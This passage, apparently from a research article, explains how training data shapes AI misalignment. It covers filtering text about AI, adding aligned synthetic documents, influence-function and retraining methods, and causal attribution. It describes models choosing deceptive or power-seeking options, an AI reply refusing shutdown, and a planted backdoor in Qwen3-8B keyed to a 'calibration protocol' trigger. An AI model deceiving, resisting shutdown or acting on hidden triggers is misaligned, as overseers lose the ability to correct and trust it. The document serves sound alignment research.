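Tice and colleagues designed the list to catch all 230 documents in a labelled sample that showed AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the corpus. They accepted that it would also catch a lot of harmless text. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most common triggers. One removed document reported on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. Another was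 a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course, though a guest also predicted genocidal conflict between humans and any equally intelligent species.

They filled the gap with documents drawn at random from the remaining text, so the model trained on that text about 1.1 times on average. That is too little repetition to be a likely cause of a 14-point difference. The filtered model was also about as capable as the unfiltered one. After post-training, it averaged 48% on seven general tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model.

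The 31% is therefore the share attributable to nearly all text about AI, not just stories about evil AI, along with whatever else the blocklist caught. Some of the effect may come from those stories, some from research papers that describe how models misbehave, and some from neutral text that teaches a model what an AI is. Separating these would take at least one more corpus, in which neutral text about AI replaced only the hostile portrayals.

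A personality test that scored the models' answers to everyday situations for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy gives another reason for caution. The filtered base model scored higher on these traits than the unfiltered one, so the attributable fraction for them would be negative. Tice and colleagues suspect that the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to random. If so, removing text about AI made the model choose better in scenarios about deception and power, but didn't make it better behaved in general.

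Kyle O'Brien, one of the researchers, has since described the gain from filtering as a modest improvement in a simple evaluation. The researchers did not make filtering a central recommendation because adding good examples worked far better.

### Filtering and good examples together

An appendix gives results for a model trained on the filtered corpus with the aligned documents added. Comparing this model with three of the main models shows the filter's effect with and without those documents.

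| | Covered: unfiltered | Covered: filtered | Held-out: unfiltered | Held-out: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added documents | 44.7% | 30.9% | 39.6% | 21.7% |
| Aligned documents added | 9.2% | 4.2% | 5.9% | 4.0% |

On the covered questions, filtering lowers the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points without the aligned documents and by 5 points with them. The relative reduction is larger with the aligned documents (54%, compared with 31% without them), because there are few misaligned choices to begin with. On the held-out questions, the relative reduction is smaller with the aligned documents (32%, compared with 45%). Filtering removes the same text in each case, so the percentage attributed to that text depends on what else is in the corpus.

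The benefit of filtering also depends on when the model is trained on the aligned documents. When they came in the extra stage after midtraining, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option on 0.9% of the covered questions and the filtered model on 2.8%. A difference this small could be due to chance in training, but it gives no reason to think filtering helps once a model has been trained on many aligned documents at the end.

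Tice and colleagues also added fiction about virtuous AI to the midtraining data, but it had much less effect than the synthetic documents. The fiction included public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion. Most of the text in these stories is plot and scenery, and they rarely show high-stakes choices like those in the test. The synthetic documents are almost entirely about such choices, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity to the test may be the main reason these documents worked.

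The good results on the held-out questions only partly resolve that concern. Those questions have new themes, but the same model wrote them in the same format, with one option that is plainly worse. GPT-5.2 picked the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A model could therefore do well by learning that an AI in such a scenario takes the obviously good option, without behaving any better when the good option is harder to recognise.

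### After post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, which included about 150,000 examples on safety. Tice and colleagues tested them again with different system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before the question. These are the rates on the covered questions:

| Training corpus | Base model | No system prompt | "You are an AI assistant" | "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" |
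|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned documents added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Aligned documents added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

Without a system prompt, post-training improved the unfiltered model's score by about 10 points and left the filtered model's score unchanged. The share of misaligned choices attributable to text about AI fell from 31% to 12%. Adding one sentence to the prompt telling the models that they were AI assistants raised that share to 23%, mainly because the unfiltered model did worse with that prompt.

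The model with added documents on misaligned AI chose the misaligned option most often before post-training, but afterwards it did so less often than the unfiltered model with every prompt. On the held-out questions without a system prompt, its rate after post-training was 19.0%, against 29.2% for the unfiltered model. The documents therefore look harmful if one tests only the base models, but helpful if one tests only the finished assistants.

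The reversal depended on timing. The two models trained on the documents about misaligned AI only late in training finished at 44.6% and 45.7% on the covered questions without a system prompt, about 10 points above the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, an idea with some support from other experiments. Oddly, the misalignment rate of the model trained on the documents throughout dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, although the proportion of documents on misaligned AI hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious mistake in the set-up that would explain this.

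Without a system prompt, the model trained on the aligned documents did slightly worse after post-training, going from 9.2% to 13.2%. The safety examples used in post-training were mostly about harmful requests from users, while the test is about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power. Examples closer to the test might have narrowed the gaps between the models further.

The remaining differences were fairly durable. Further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code left the models close to their post-training rates. But the aligned documents did not protect the models against fine-tuning on narrowly harmful advice. After training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, all four models gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, and no corpus consistently led to better results than the others.

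### How much could be chance

The standard errors on all these rates are at most about 2 percentage points, but they reflect only variation in prompt format, not differences between training runs. The benefit of the aligned documents is the best-supported result. Six base models were trained on these documents, at three stages and with or without filtering, and all six chose the misaligned option less than 10% of the time. Some of the six share a pretraining run, so they aren't fully independent, but chance is very unlikely to explain all six results. The 31% for text about AI is less well supported because it relies on one filtered and one unfiltered model, and the unfiltered model's pretraining came from a different project. The gap of 14 points is probably too large to be chance alone, but a second pair of runs could easily move the fraction to 20% or 40%.

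Tice and colleagues put the cost of one model at about $35,000, so training five models on each of these two corpora would cost about $350,000. Artificial data is a cheaper option. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a small synthetic world and varied the share of the pretraining corpus that came from a misaligned variant of the data. For easy tasks, this share had little effect on how widely misbehaviour spread after later fine-tuning. For harder tasks, the spread seemed to depend on earlier exposure to the misaligned variant. According to the paper, the same experiment in natural language would be too expensive to run at a scale that would give statistically meaningful results.

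### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* partially replicated the experiment in March 2026. The company trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini, on 230,000 of the aligned documents and another copy on 230,000 of the misaligned ones. It trained a third copy on neither set. It then gave all three copies reasoning training in subjects such as mathematics and coding, but no safety training.

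On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller and all three behaved much better than the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The order didn't hold on the other tests. In chat tests, which covered deception, blackmail and other behavior, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly had similar results, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

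In that model, training on documents about misaligned AI did not cause misaligned behaviour outside the multiple-choice format. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may help by making the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. Training a fourth copy on unrelated documents would have shown whether the subject mattered. The replication also doesn't test the 31%, because nobody removed the ordinary text about AI from the model's pretraining corpus.

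Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) included a control with unrelated text in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers who choose which trading ship to send. In some documents the dispatchers follow a charter of rules, and in others they maximise profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, even though the model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

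A large effect of midtraining text can therefore vanish after a small change in later data. Tice and colleagues used post-training data with few examples about AI systems seeking power, so the effects of pretraining may have stayed unusually visible. Baines and colleagues also replaced documents that showed dispatchers applying certain rules with the same amount of text that only described those rules being followed. The model then applied the rules less often in new situations. The synthetic documents behind the 80% figure are full of AI systems making specific choices, and general praise of well-behaved AI might have achieved much less.

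The amount of added text may also affect whether its effects last through later training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of that compassion, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers instead. The advantage disappeared after instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. Tice and colleagues added millions of documents, and the differences they produced lasted through training on more than two million conversations.

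## The comparison built into each attribution method

Tice and colleagues had to train new models to measure the effect of text about AI. Most claims about particular documents rely not on such experiments but on training data attribution, which scores each document for its effect on a behaviour. Each score implies a comparison with an altered model, which is often not the one a reader would imagine.

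### Three choices behind a score

The three choices that Li and colleagues require of any influence claim have symbols in their framework: B for the measure of behaviour, P for the intervention on the data and T for the counterfactual training process. The influence of training example k on a query q is then

I(q, k) = E[B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ)]

The query q is the prompt whose response needs explaining. The actual model has weights θ, and θₖ are the weights that T produces after P changes example k. B turns a model's response to q into a single number, such as the probability of a certain answer. E is the average over any randomness in training or testing. If P removes the example and the result is negative, the example had been supporting the behaviour.

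The attributable fraction fits this formula. In the invented example of the lying model, B is the rate of lying over 1,000 scenarios, P is the replacement of the robot stories with other novels, and T is training from scratch. The influence is 0.09 − 0.12 = −0.03. Dividing the size of that drop by 0.12 gives the attributable fraction of 25%.

Attribution methods rarely make these choices. For B they mostly use the loss on a single output, which measures how improbable that text is under the model. Dividing a change in loss by R1 doesn't give a share of harmful outputs, so a high attribution score is not an attributable fraction.

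When two methods disagree about which documents matter, they may be estimating different quantities, which Li and colleagues call specification mismatch. Or they may be estimating the same quantity with different accuracy, which is approximation error. Better computation reduces approximation error but can't resolve a mismatch.

### What the methods compare

| Method | Change to the data | Training after the change | Question it answers |
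|---|---|---|---|
| Text or feature similarity | None | None | Which documents resemble the output? |
| One gradient step | One extra copy of the document | A single step from the finished model | What would seeing the document once more do now? |
| TracIn | More or less weight on the document | The original run, sampled at saved checkpoints | How far did training on the document push the model towards the output? |
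| Influence function | A tiny change in the document's weight | A small adjustment near the finished model | How sensitive is the finished model to the document? |
| Leave-one-out retraining | The document removed | Full retraining | What if the corpus had lacked this document? |
| Group removal | A whole group removed | Full retraining, or an approximation | What if the corpus had lacked this kind of document? |
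| Random subsets | The document present in some subsets and absent from others | Many full retrainings | What does the document add to a typical smaller corpus? |

Similarity requires the least computation of the methods and involves no explicit counterfactual. However, Li and colleagues show that one kind, similarity between a model's internal features, equals the effect of an artificial training step. This step adjusts only a linear layer on top of the model and ignores the correct answer to the training example, so few people who ask why a model lied want to know its effect.

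One gradient step is closer to real training. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. A step of size η on document z changes B by approximately −η∇B · ∇L(z), where L(z) is the loss on z and · is the dot product. If B is the loss on a harmful output and the two gradients point the same way, more training on z would make that output more likely.

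TracIn (2020) adds up these products over checkpoints saved during training, weighting each by the step size at that checkpoint. It can therefore detect a document that mattered early on but no longer affects the finished model's gradients. However, it treats the effect of each update as if later training left it unchanged. Other trajectory methods also follow that effect through the rest of the run. According to *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), several of them estimate the result of leaving an example out of one update and then repeating the rest of the run as it was. A document that appears in several updates would still be present in the others.

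Leave-one-out retraining makes the comparison most people have in mind, for one document at a time. The measured effect of a single document is often close to zero because other documents contain the same material. Most public claims are about a kind of text, so group removal is the relevant comparison for them. For image generators, Murata and colleagues approximate group removal by unlearning, further training that removes a group's influence from the finished model. On a collection of small images, this was about 100 times faster than retraining.

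They checked their results against models retrained without each group. For the artistic styles, however, those models started from a fixed pretrained model, so each style was removed only from the later training, and anything the pretrained model had already learned about it remained.

In the random-subset method, researchers train many models on different random parts of the corpus, then compare the models trained with a given document to those trained without it. If two documents state the same fact, removing either one from the full corpus changes nothing. But when each model is trained on a random half of the corpus, the other document is missing about half the time, so each document makes a difference in about half of the comparisons. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, group this method with leave-one-out retraining and with the Shapley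 value, which averages over subsets of every size.

### What influence functions estimate in a neural network

Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s, and researchers brought them to deep learning in 2017. Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training documents, and suppose that training has found the weights that minimise it. Now give document z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new weights satisfy

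∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. Therefore

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Multiplying by the gradient of B gives the rate at which the behaviour changes as the document gains weight. Removing the document corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the estimated effect of removal on B is (1/N)∇B · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ). Unlike a single gradient step, this estimate includes the factor H⁻¹, which accounts for the other documents, whose loss rises more under some changes to the model's weights than others.

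The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. It also extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in weight to complete removal. Simple statistical models can satisfy these conditions, but neural networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training before it reaches one.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) worked out what this does to the estimates in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They divided the gap between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

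- Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from retraining that starts at the finished weights.
- To make H invertible, researchers add a damping term, which in effect penalises moving away from the finished weights.
- If the original training stopped early, retraining from the finished weights mostly shows the effect of training for longer.
- The straight-line approximation introduces some error.
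- So does the approximate calculation of H⁻¹.

The first three parts accounted for most of the gap. In Li and colleagues' terms, these are specification mismatches because they are differences in the question, while the last two are approximation errors.

Bae and colleagues then defined the quantity that influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the finished weights θˢ and finds the weights that minimise

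(1/N) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions f on the training inputs xᵢ, with D measuring the size of each change. The second rewards a higher loss on z, as if the model had trained on it less. The third, whose strength is λ, keeps the weights close to where they were. The result is the finished model adjusted slightly away from one document, rather than a model that never trained on it.

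The experiment used five networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. For each network, 20 pictures were removed from the training data, one at a time. The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and the actual change in loss under each comparison, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
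| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty pictures is a small sample, so the exact retraining correlations mean little, but the contrast with the last column is clear. Influence functions predicted the effect of retraining well for logistic regression, which meets the assumptions of the derivation.

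In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled the method up to language models with 52 billion parameters. One query was an AI assistant's reply refusing to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential passage they found was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply, and one was about bishops in colonial America.

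The method estimates that giving the Hal passage slightly more weight would make the reply more likely in a model close to the finished one. This doesn't show that fiction about AI teaches models to resist shutdown, or that a model trained without the novel would have agreed to be shut down. Grosse and colleagues validated their calculations against the PBRF and left open how well the PBRF reflects training as a whole. They could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, and they analysed pretrained models, although the reply came from a fine-tuned assistant. They also found that influence was spread over many passages, so removing any single one would probably have changed little.

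In 2025, Mlodozeniec and colleagues gave influence functions a firmer mathematical basis. They showed that, under certain assumptions and for a long enough training run, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through the whole run. This holds even if the training loss has no single minimum. Differentiating through the run directly tends to be more accurate but takes more computation.

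Deng and colleagues found a large error in attribution methods that follow the training run. These methods assumed stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, but developers almost always use AdamW, which rescales each update using past gradients. At the highest of three learning rates, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation with exact results from 0.37 to 0.73 for the language model GPT-2 and from 0.16 to 0.28 for Llama 3.2-1B, a newer and larger model. At the lowest rate, the correlation for Llama 3.2-1B rose from 0.33 to 0.67.

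The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the amount of training that followed the omitted example. Pretraining runs are very long, so estimates for documents used early in pretraining are probably among the least reliable.

### Exact answers that disagree

To separate mismatch from error, Li and colleagues ranked 1,000 training pictures by their influence on a clothing classifier, changing one component of the specification at a time. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way and 0 when they agree on half the pairs.

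| Component changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and margin over the best wrong answer | 0.747 | 87% |
| Behaviour | Loss and raw score for the answer | 0.408 | 70% |
| Intervention | Removal and a tiny increase in weight | 0.980 | 99% |
| Intervention | Removal and a much larger increase in weight | 0.771 | 89% |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 98% |
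| Training process | One step and influence function | 0.043 | 52% |

The raw score differs from the loss because a picture can raise the model's score for "shirt" while raising its score for "coat" even more. The loss on a shirt then goes up even though its raw score has also risen.

In the last row of the table, the ranking by one further training step had almost nothing in common with the ranking by an influence function, so calling both "influence" is misleading. Removal and a tiny change in weight gave almost identical rankings, but that agreement depends on the model being simple. In a small neural network trained on photographs, removal and reweighting gave nearly unrelated rankings, with a tau of −0.05 or 0.06 depending on the size of the weight change.

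Li and colleagues then kept the specification fixed and compared approximate scores with exact ones. Agreement fell as the steps became larger, except when B was the raw score. In this classifier the raw score is a linear function of the weights, so a linear approximation of it has no error.

### A planted behaviour in Qwen3-8B

Nobody knows the true influence of each document in a large language model's corpus, so Li and colleagues planted a behaviour with a known source. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 5,000 school science questions. In 500 of these, the prompt contained a label for an activating context and a trigger phrase about a "calibration protocol", and the answer was wrong. Another 500 paired the trigger with a different context and had the correct answer. The remaining 4,000 had no trigger. After training, the model gave the planted wrong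 answer to 80.9% of new questions that had both the trigger and the activating context. Its accuracy on other questions stayed at about 94%.

An attribution method should rank the 500 planted examples first. Its detection score is 1 if it does and about 0.1 if it ranks examples at random. With the same model and data, TracIn scored 0.481 when B was the loss on the whole response and 0.872 when B was the model's raw score for the planted answer. When B was the loss on only the explanation before the answer, TracIn scored 0.104, no better than chance.

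The format of the examples explains the difference. Each response consisted of an explanation followed by a letter, and the planted examples changed only the letter. A loss averaged over the response therefore mostly measures how well the model predicts the unaltered explanation. The 0.481 also varied much more between training runs than the result for the better measure, with a standard deviation of 0.223 compared with 0.028.

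The raw score is not always the best choice. When the researchers instead planted irrelevant explanations next to correct answers, the loss on the explanation worked best. When the task was to find mislabelled pictures, switching from loss to the raw score improved TracIn but made a version of influence functions worse. The query also matters. When the prompts lacked the trigger, or the target was the correct answer, no measure scored above 0.31 at finding the planted examples.

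Li and colleagues then removed the 500 examples that each method ranked highest and trained the model again.

| Examples removed | Share of planted examples removed | Planted answer after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, raw score | 84% | 5.3% |
| TracIn, margin | 75% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, loss on the whole response | 50% | 56.3% |
| LESS (another gradient method), margin | 24% | 80.3% |
| Random | 11% | 80.9% |
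| Harmless examples with the trigger | 0% | 81.1% |
| All planted examples | 100% | 5.0% |

The attributable fraction for TracIn's best list is (80.9 − 5.3)/80.9, or 93%. The random removals rule out the smaller dataset as the cause of the drop, and removing the harmless trigger examples shows that the trigger phrase alone wasn't responsible.

Removing about a quarter of the planted examples had almost no effect, while removing three-quarters had as much effect as removing all of them. Although the LESS list contained more than twice as many planted examples as a random list, a retraining check would still have shown no effect. Suspect documents may therefore have contributed to a behaviour even if retraining without them leaves it unchanged, because enough similar documents may remain to produce it.

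Selecting examples by the similarity of their internal features found many of the planted examples, but it also wrongly included harmless trigger examples. These made up about 21% of the selected examples, twice their share of the data. They look like the planted examples, but removing them had no effect.

### Retraining more than once

A retraining check needs good controls. *From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful check on a small model that learned from 5,000 artificial tasks to make predictions from tables of data. The researchers removed the 5% of tasks that an influence function ranked highest, then retrained from scratch with the same design and number of updates. They matched random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other chance elements, and repeated the procedure with four randomly chosen sets of tasks.

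Removing the top-ranked tasks lowered average performance on real datasets by 0.013, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing random tasks lowered it by 0.002 on average (standard deviation 0.004), and removing the lowest-ranked tasks raised it by 0.003. The influence function had therefore found tasks that mattered, though the effect was small. Bouadi and colleagues stress that the result holds for this training procedure and this removal, and isn't a fixed property of the tasks.

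The number of updates was fixed, so the comparison here is with a model that repeats the remaining data to replace what was removed, training on each remaining task about 25 times instead of 24. Li and colleagues instead kept their training settings the same, so removing a tenth of the examples probably also removed a tenth of the updates. Their random-removal control accounts for that difference.

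Bouadi and colleagues also recorded how each task had been generated, and some contained a deliberate shortcut, a misleading clue to the answer. For errors due to shortcuts, TracIn put more shortcut tasks at the top of its list than the influence function did. But among the shortcut tasks, removing those the influence function ranked highest had a larger effect than removing those TracIn ranked highest. A method can therefore be better at finding documents of the right kind without being better at finding the ones that affect the model most. Similarly, a list full of robot stories might look convincing without showing that those stories had made the model lie.

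Chance differences between runs can also distort a retraining check. Suppose five runs on the full corpus in the invented example give lying rates of 10%, 11%, 12%, 13% and 14%, and five runs without the robot stories give 7%, 8%, 9%, 10% and 11%. The averages are 12% and 9%, so the attributable fraction is 25%. Someone with only one run of each kind could get any result from −10% (10% against 11%) to 50% (14% against 7%). Matching seeds can reduce this scatter, but removing documents changes what is in each batch, so the runs still diverge.

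R1 and R0 are therefore better understood as averages over possible training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose comparing the whole distributions, for example by how much removal shifts the average, how much it changes the spread, or how far apart the two distributions are overall. In a small regression problem, the training point whose removal changed the distribution most had little effect on the average, but removing it made the outcome of training much less predictable. A developer releases one model, not an average of many, so a set of documents could matter for safety by making a very bad run more likely, even if the attributable fraction is close to zero.

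Scores that take little compute also vary between training runs. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK (a faster gradient-based method) gave inconsistent results when only the order of the training data changed. It proposes treating influence as a hypothesis test that compares two distributions of scores, one with the document in the training data and one without it. A document counts as influential if the two distributions are easy to tell apart despite the randomness of training.

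### Judging attribution by its use

Retraining checks take too much compute for most large models. Even the linear datamodel score, a less demanding substitute for leave-one-out retraining, takes hundreds of retrainings, as Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM*. Their benchmark instead tests attribution on practical tasks, such as finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 ordinary conversations. No method was best on every task, and on some tasks simpler tools, such as a language model used as a classifier, did as well or better. Attribution methods did much worse when the ordinary data included safe refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style.

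*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should judge attribution by whether it improves decisions about pretraining data. A ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it. But if researchers can work out what the top documents have in common, they can turn that property into a rule for choosing new data and test it.

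Matlin and colleagues separate past contribution from future value. A document that helped a model learn arithmetic may add nothing once the model can do arithmetic, while a document that had no effect early on may become useful later. They also hold that removal, reweighting and replacement each need their own evidence. Their paper matches types of claim to types of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
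|---|---|---|
| These data contributed | Attribution scores for a stated behaviour and comparison | Whether the data would help in later training |
| This property explains why | Inspection of the documents, including rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on that property |
| The relationship predicts new cases | Predictions tested on fresh evidence | What happens when someone changes the data |
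| Changing the data helps | A comparison that isolates the change | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the result transfers |
| The data shape the model's computation in this way | A separately validated account of the mechanism | Which data to choose next |

Their main example is an attempt by Zachary Coalson and colleagues to make a small language model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and odd words in harmless text. When the researchers scored individual words in context and suppressed the learning of toxic ones, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. The failed deletion showed that whole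 documents were the wrong unit.

Usefulness is a sensible test for a developer choosing data, but it doesn't show who or what is to blame. A rule that avoids robot stories might produce a more honest model because it also avoids low-quality fiction. The rule would then be useful even though the explanation behind it was wrong. Or the stories might really have caused the lying, but attribution would be unnecessary if a classifier that takes little compute could remove them just as well. Assigning blame requires the evidence in the fourth row of the table, with the suspected data as the change being tested.

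Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments, but they specify one that could prove them wrong. Researchers would derive a rule from one corpus and use it to select data from another, with at least three training runs for each method. Competing methods, such as simple quality classifiers, would get the same total compute, including the compute used for attribution. If the rule failed to beat those methods on two different target abilities, Matlin and colleagues would consider their position refuted at that scale.

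## Why the shares blamed on different sources do not add up to 100%

Each source's attributable fraction comes from its own comparison, in which that source is missing from the corpus and all the others are still there. The fractions for different sources therefore need not add up to 100%, and they can't be read as a breakdown of a model's harmful outputs, such as 40% due to web forums, 35% to fiction and 25% to everything else.

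### Causes with several components

Epidemiologists often explain this with a model that Kenneth Rothman proposed in 1976. In this model, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease. Each condition is a component cause, and the set is no longer sufficient if any component is missing. The model is called the "causal pie model" because diagrams show a sufficient cause as a pie and its components as slices. A disease can have many sufficient causes, and one component can appear in several of them.

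*The causal pie model* adapts Rothman's example of the lights in a house. The lights need bulbs, wiring, closed switches, a power grid and a power source. Without any one of these the house is dark, so each is responsible for 100% of the light and the total is 500%.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give a medical example with invented rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years:

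| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Suppose all these differences are causal. If the people who both smoke and drink had never smoked, their rate would be 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 9/12, or 75%, of their cancers. If they had never drunk alcohol, their rate would be 4, so drinking accounts for 8/12, or 67%. The two fractions total 142%, but removing both habits would prevent only 11 of every 12 cases, or 92%.

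The extra 50 percentage points come from counting some cases twice. Smoking alone adds 3 to the basic rate of 1, and drinking alone adds 2. If the two habits acted separately, people with both would have a rate of 6. Their actual rate is 12, so half of their cancers occur only because the habits act together, and the fraction blamed on each habit includes that half. A case of disease can have any number of component causes, so Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum of such fractions has no upper limit.

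They also retell an example about chickens. In some strains, birds fed on yellow corn develop yellow shanks (lower legs). A farmer who keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn sees yellow shanks in only one strain and considers the trait genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some of the birds white corn, and attributes the trait to diet. AI developers can disagree for the same reason. Suppose a behaviour requires both a certain kind of fiction in pretraining and a certain kind of reward in post-training. A company that varies only its pretraining data will blame the fiction, while one that varies only the rewards will blame the rewards.

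### Partners and substitutes

Suppose a model's training data includes two sources, A and B. In the "partners" case, the model learns to write persuasive emails from A and learns from B how a certain bank deals with customers, and it needs both sources to write a convincing scam. In the "substitutes" case, A and B are websites with mostly the same scam emails, so either is enough. The table also includes a third case, in which each source independently raises the rate of harm by 20 percentage points.

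| | Partners | Independent | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of harm with neither source | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Rate with A alone or B alone | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Rate with both | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Harm prevented by removing one source | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Sum of the two separate fractions | 160% | 80% | 0% |
| Harm prevented by removing both | 80% | 80% | 80% |

When A and B are partners, removing A lowers the harm rate from 50% to 10%, so A's attributable fraction is (50 − 10)/50, or 80%. B's is also 80%, so the fractions total 160%. When they are substitutes, removing either source alone prevents no harm, but removing both prevents 80% of it. The developer's finished model has a harm rate of 50% in every case, so testing it can't show which case applies.

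Benichou reports a general condition for separate fractions to add up to the joint fraction: either nobody has both exposures, or the effects of the exposures on risk are additive. A model trained on both sources has both exposures whenever it produces an output, so the fractions add up only if the effects are additive, which nothing about language models guarantees.

The experiment by Tice and colleagues on text about AI is a real example of shares that total more than 100%. Their original corpus contained a lot of text about AI and lacked the synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, and both features raised the rate of misaligned choices. On the covered questions, filtering out the text about AI prevented 31% of the misaligned choices, and adding the documents instead prevented 79%. These total 110%, but doing both prevented only 91%. About a fifth of the misaligned choices seem to have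 required both features, so either change alone was enough to prevent them.

### The habit of making causes total 100%

*Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) found this mistake in several prominent pieces of health research. In 1981, Richard Doll and Richard Peto published a table of the causes of cancer deaths in the United States. It attributed 30% of deaths to tobacco, 35% to diet and smaller shares to other factors, and the best estimates added up to 97%. Doll and Peto knew that one cancer could have several causes and warned readers not to add the figures, but many still treated them as shares of a whole. In 1985, Peto published nearly the same table with a new row that gave the total as "200 or more".

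Assuming that the shares must add up to 100% can lead to bad arguments about how much is left for other causes. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health estimated that as much as 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other factors already accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40% was left. The estimate may well have been too high, but Rothman and Greenland point out that the critics' argument doesn't show this, because the same case of cancer can be due to both asbestos and cigarettes. Similarly, even if different post-training would prevent 90% of a model's lies, stories about treacherous robots in its pretraining data could still account for 25% of them.

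A related mistake is to treat the remainder as the share due to unknown causes. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* gives the example of breast cancer. The reported fraction for the major risk factors is about 25%, which has led people to say that the other 75% of cases aren't attributable to known causes. But unknown causes may also have been necessary for the 25%.

Assigning each case to exactly one cause guarantees a total of 100%. The Global Burden of Disease study does this by assigning each unit of health loss to a single immediate cause, such as a particular disease. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* objects that this makes causes look independent, as if removing one would reduce health loss by exactly the amount attributed to it. An attribution tool that named one top document for every harmful output would make training documents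 look independent in the same way.

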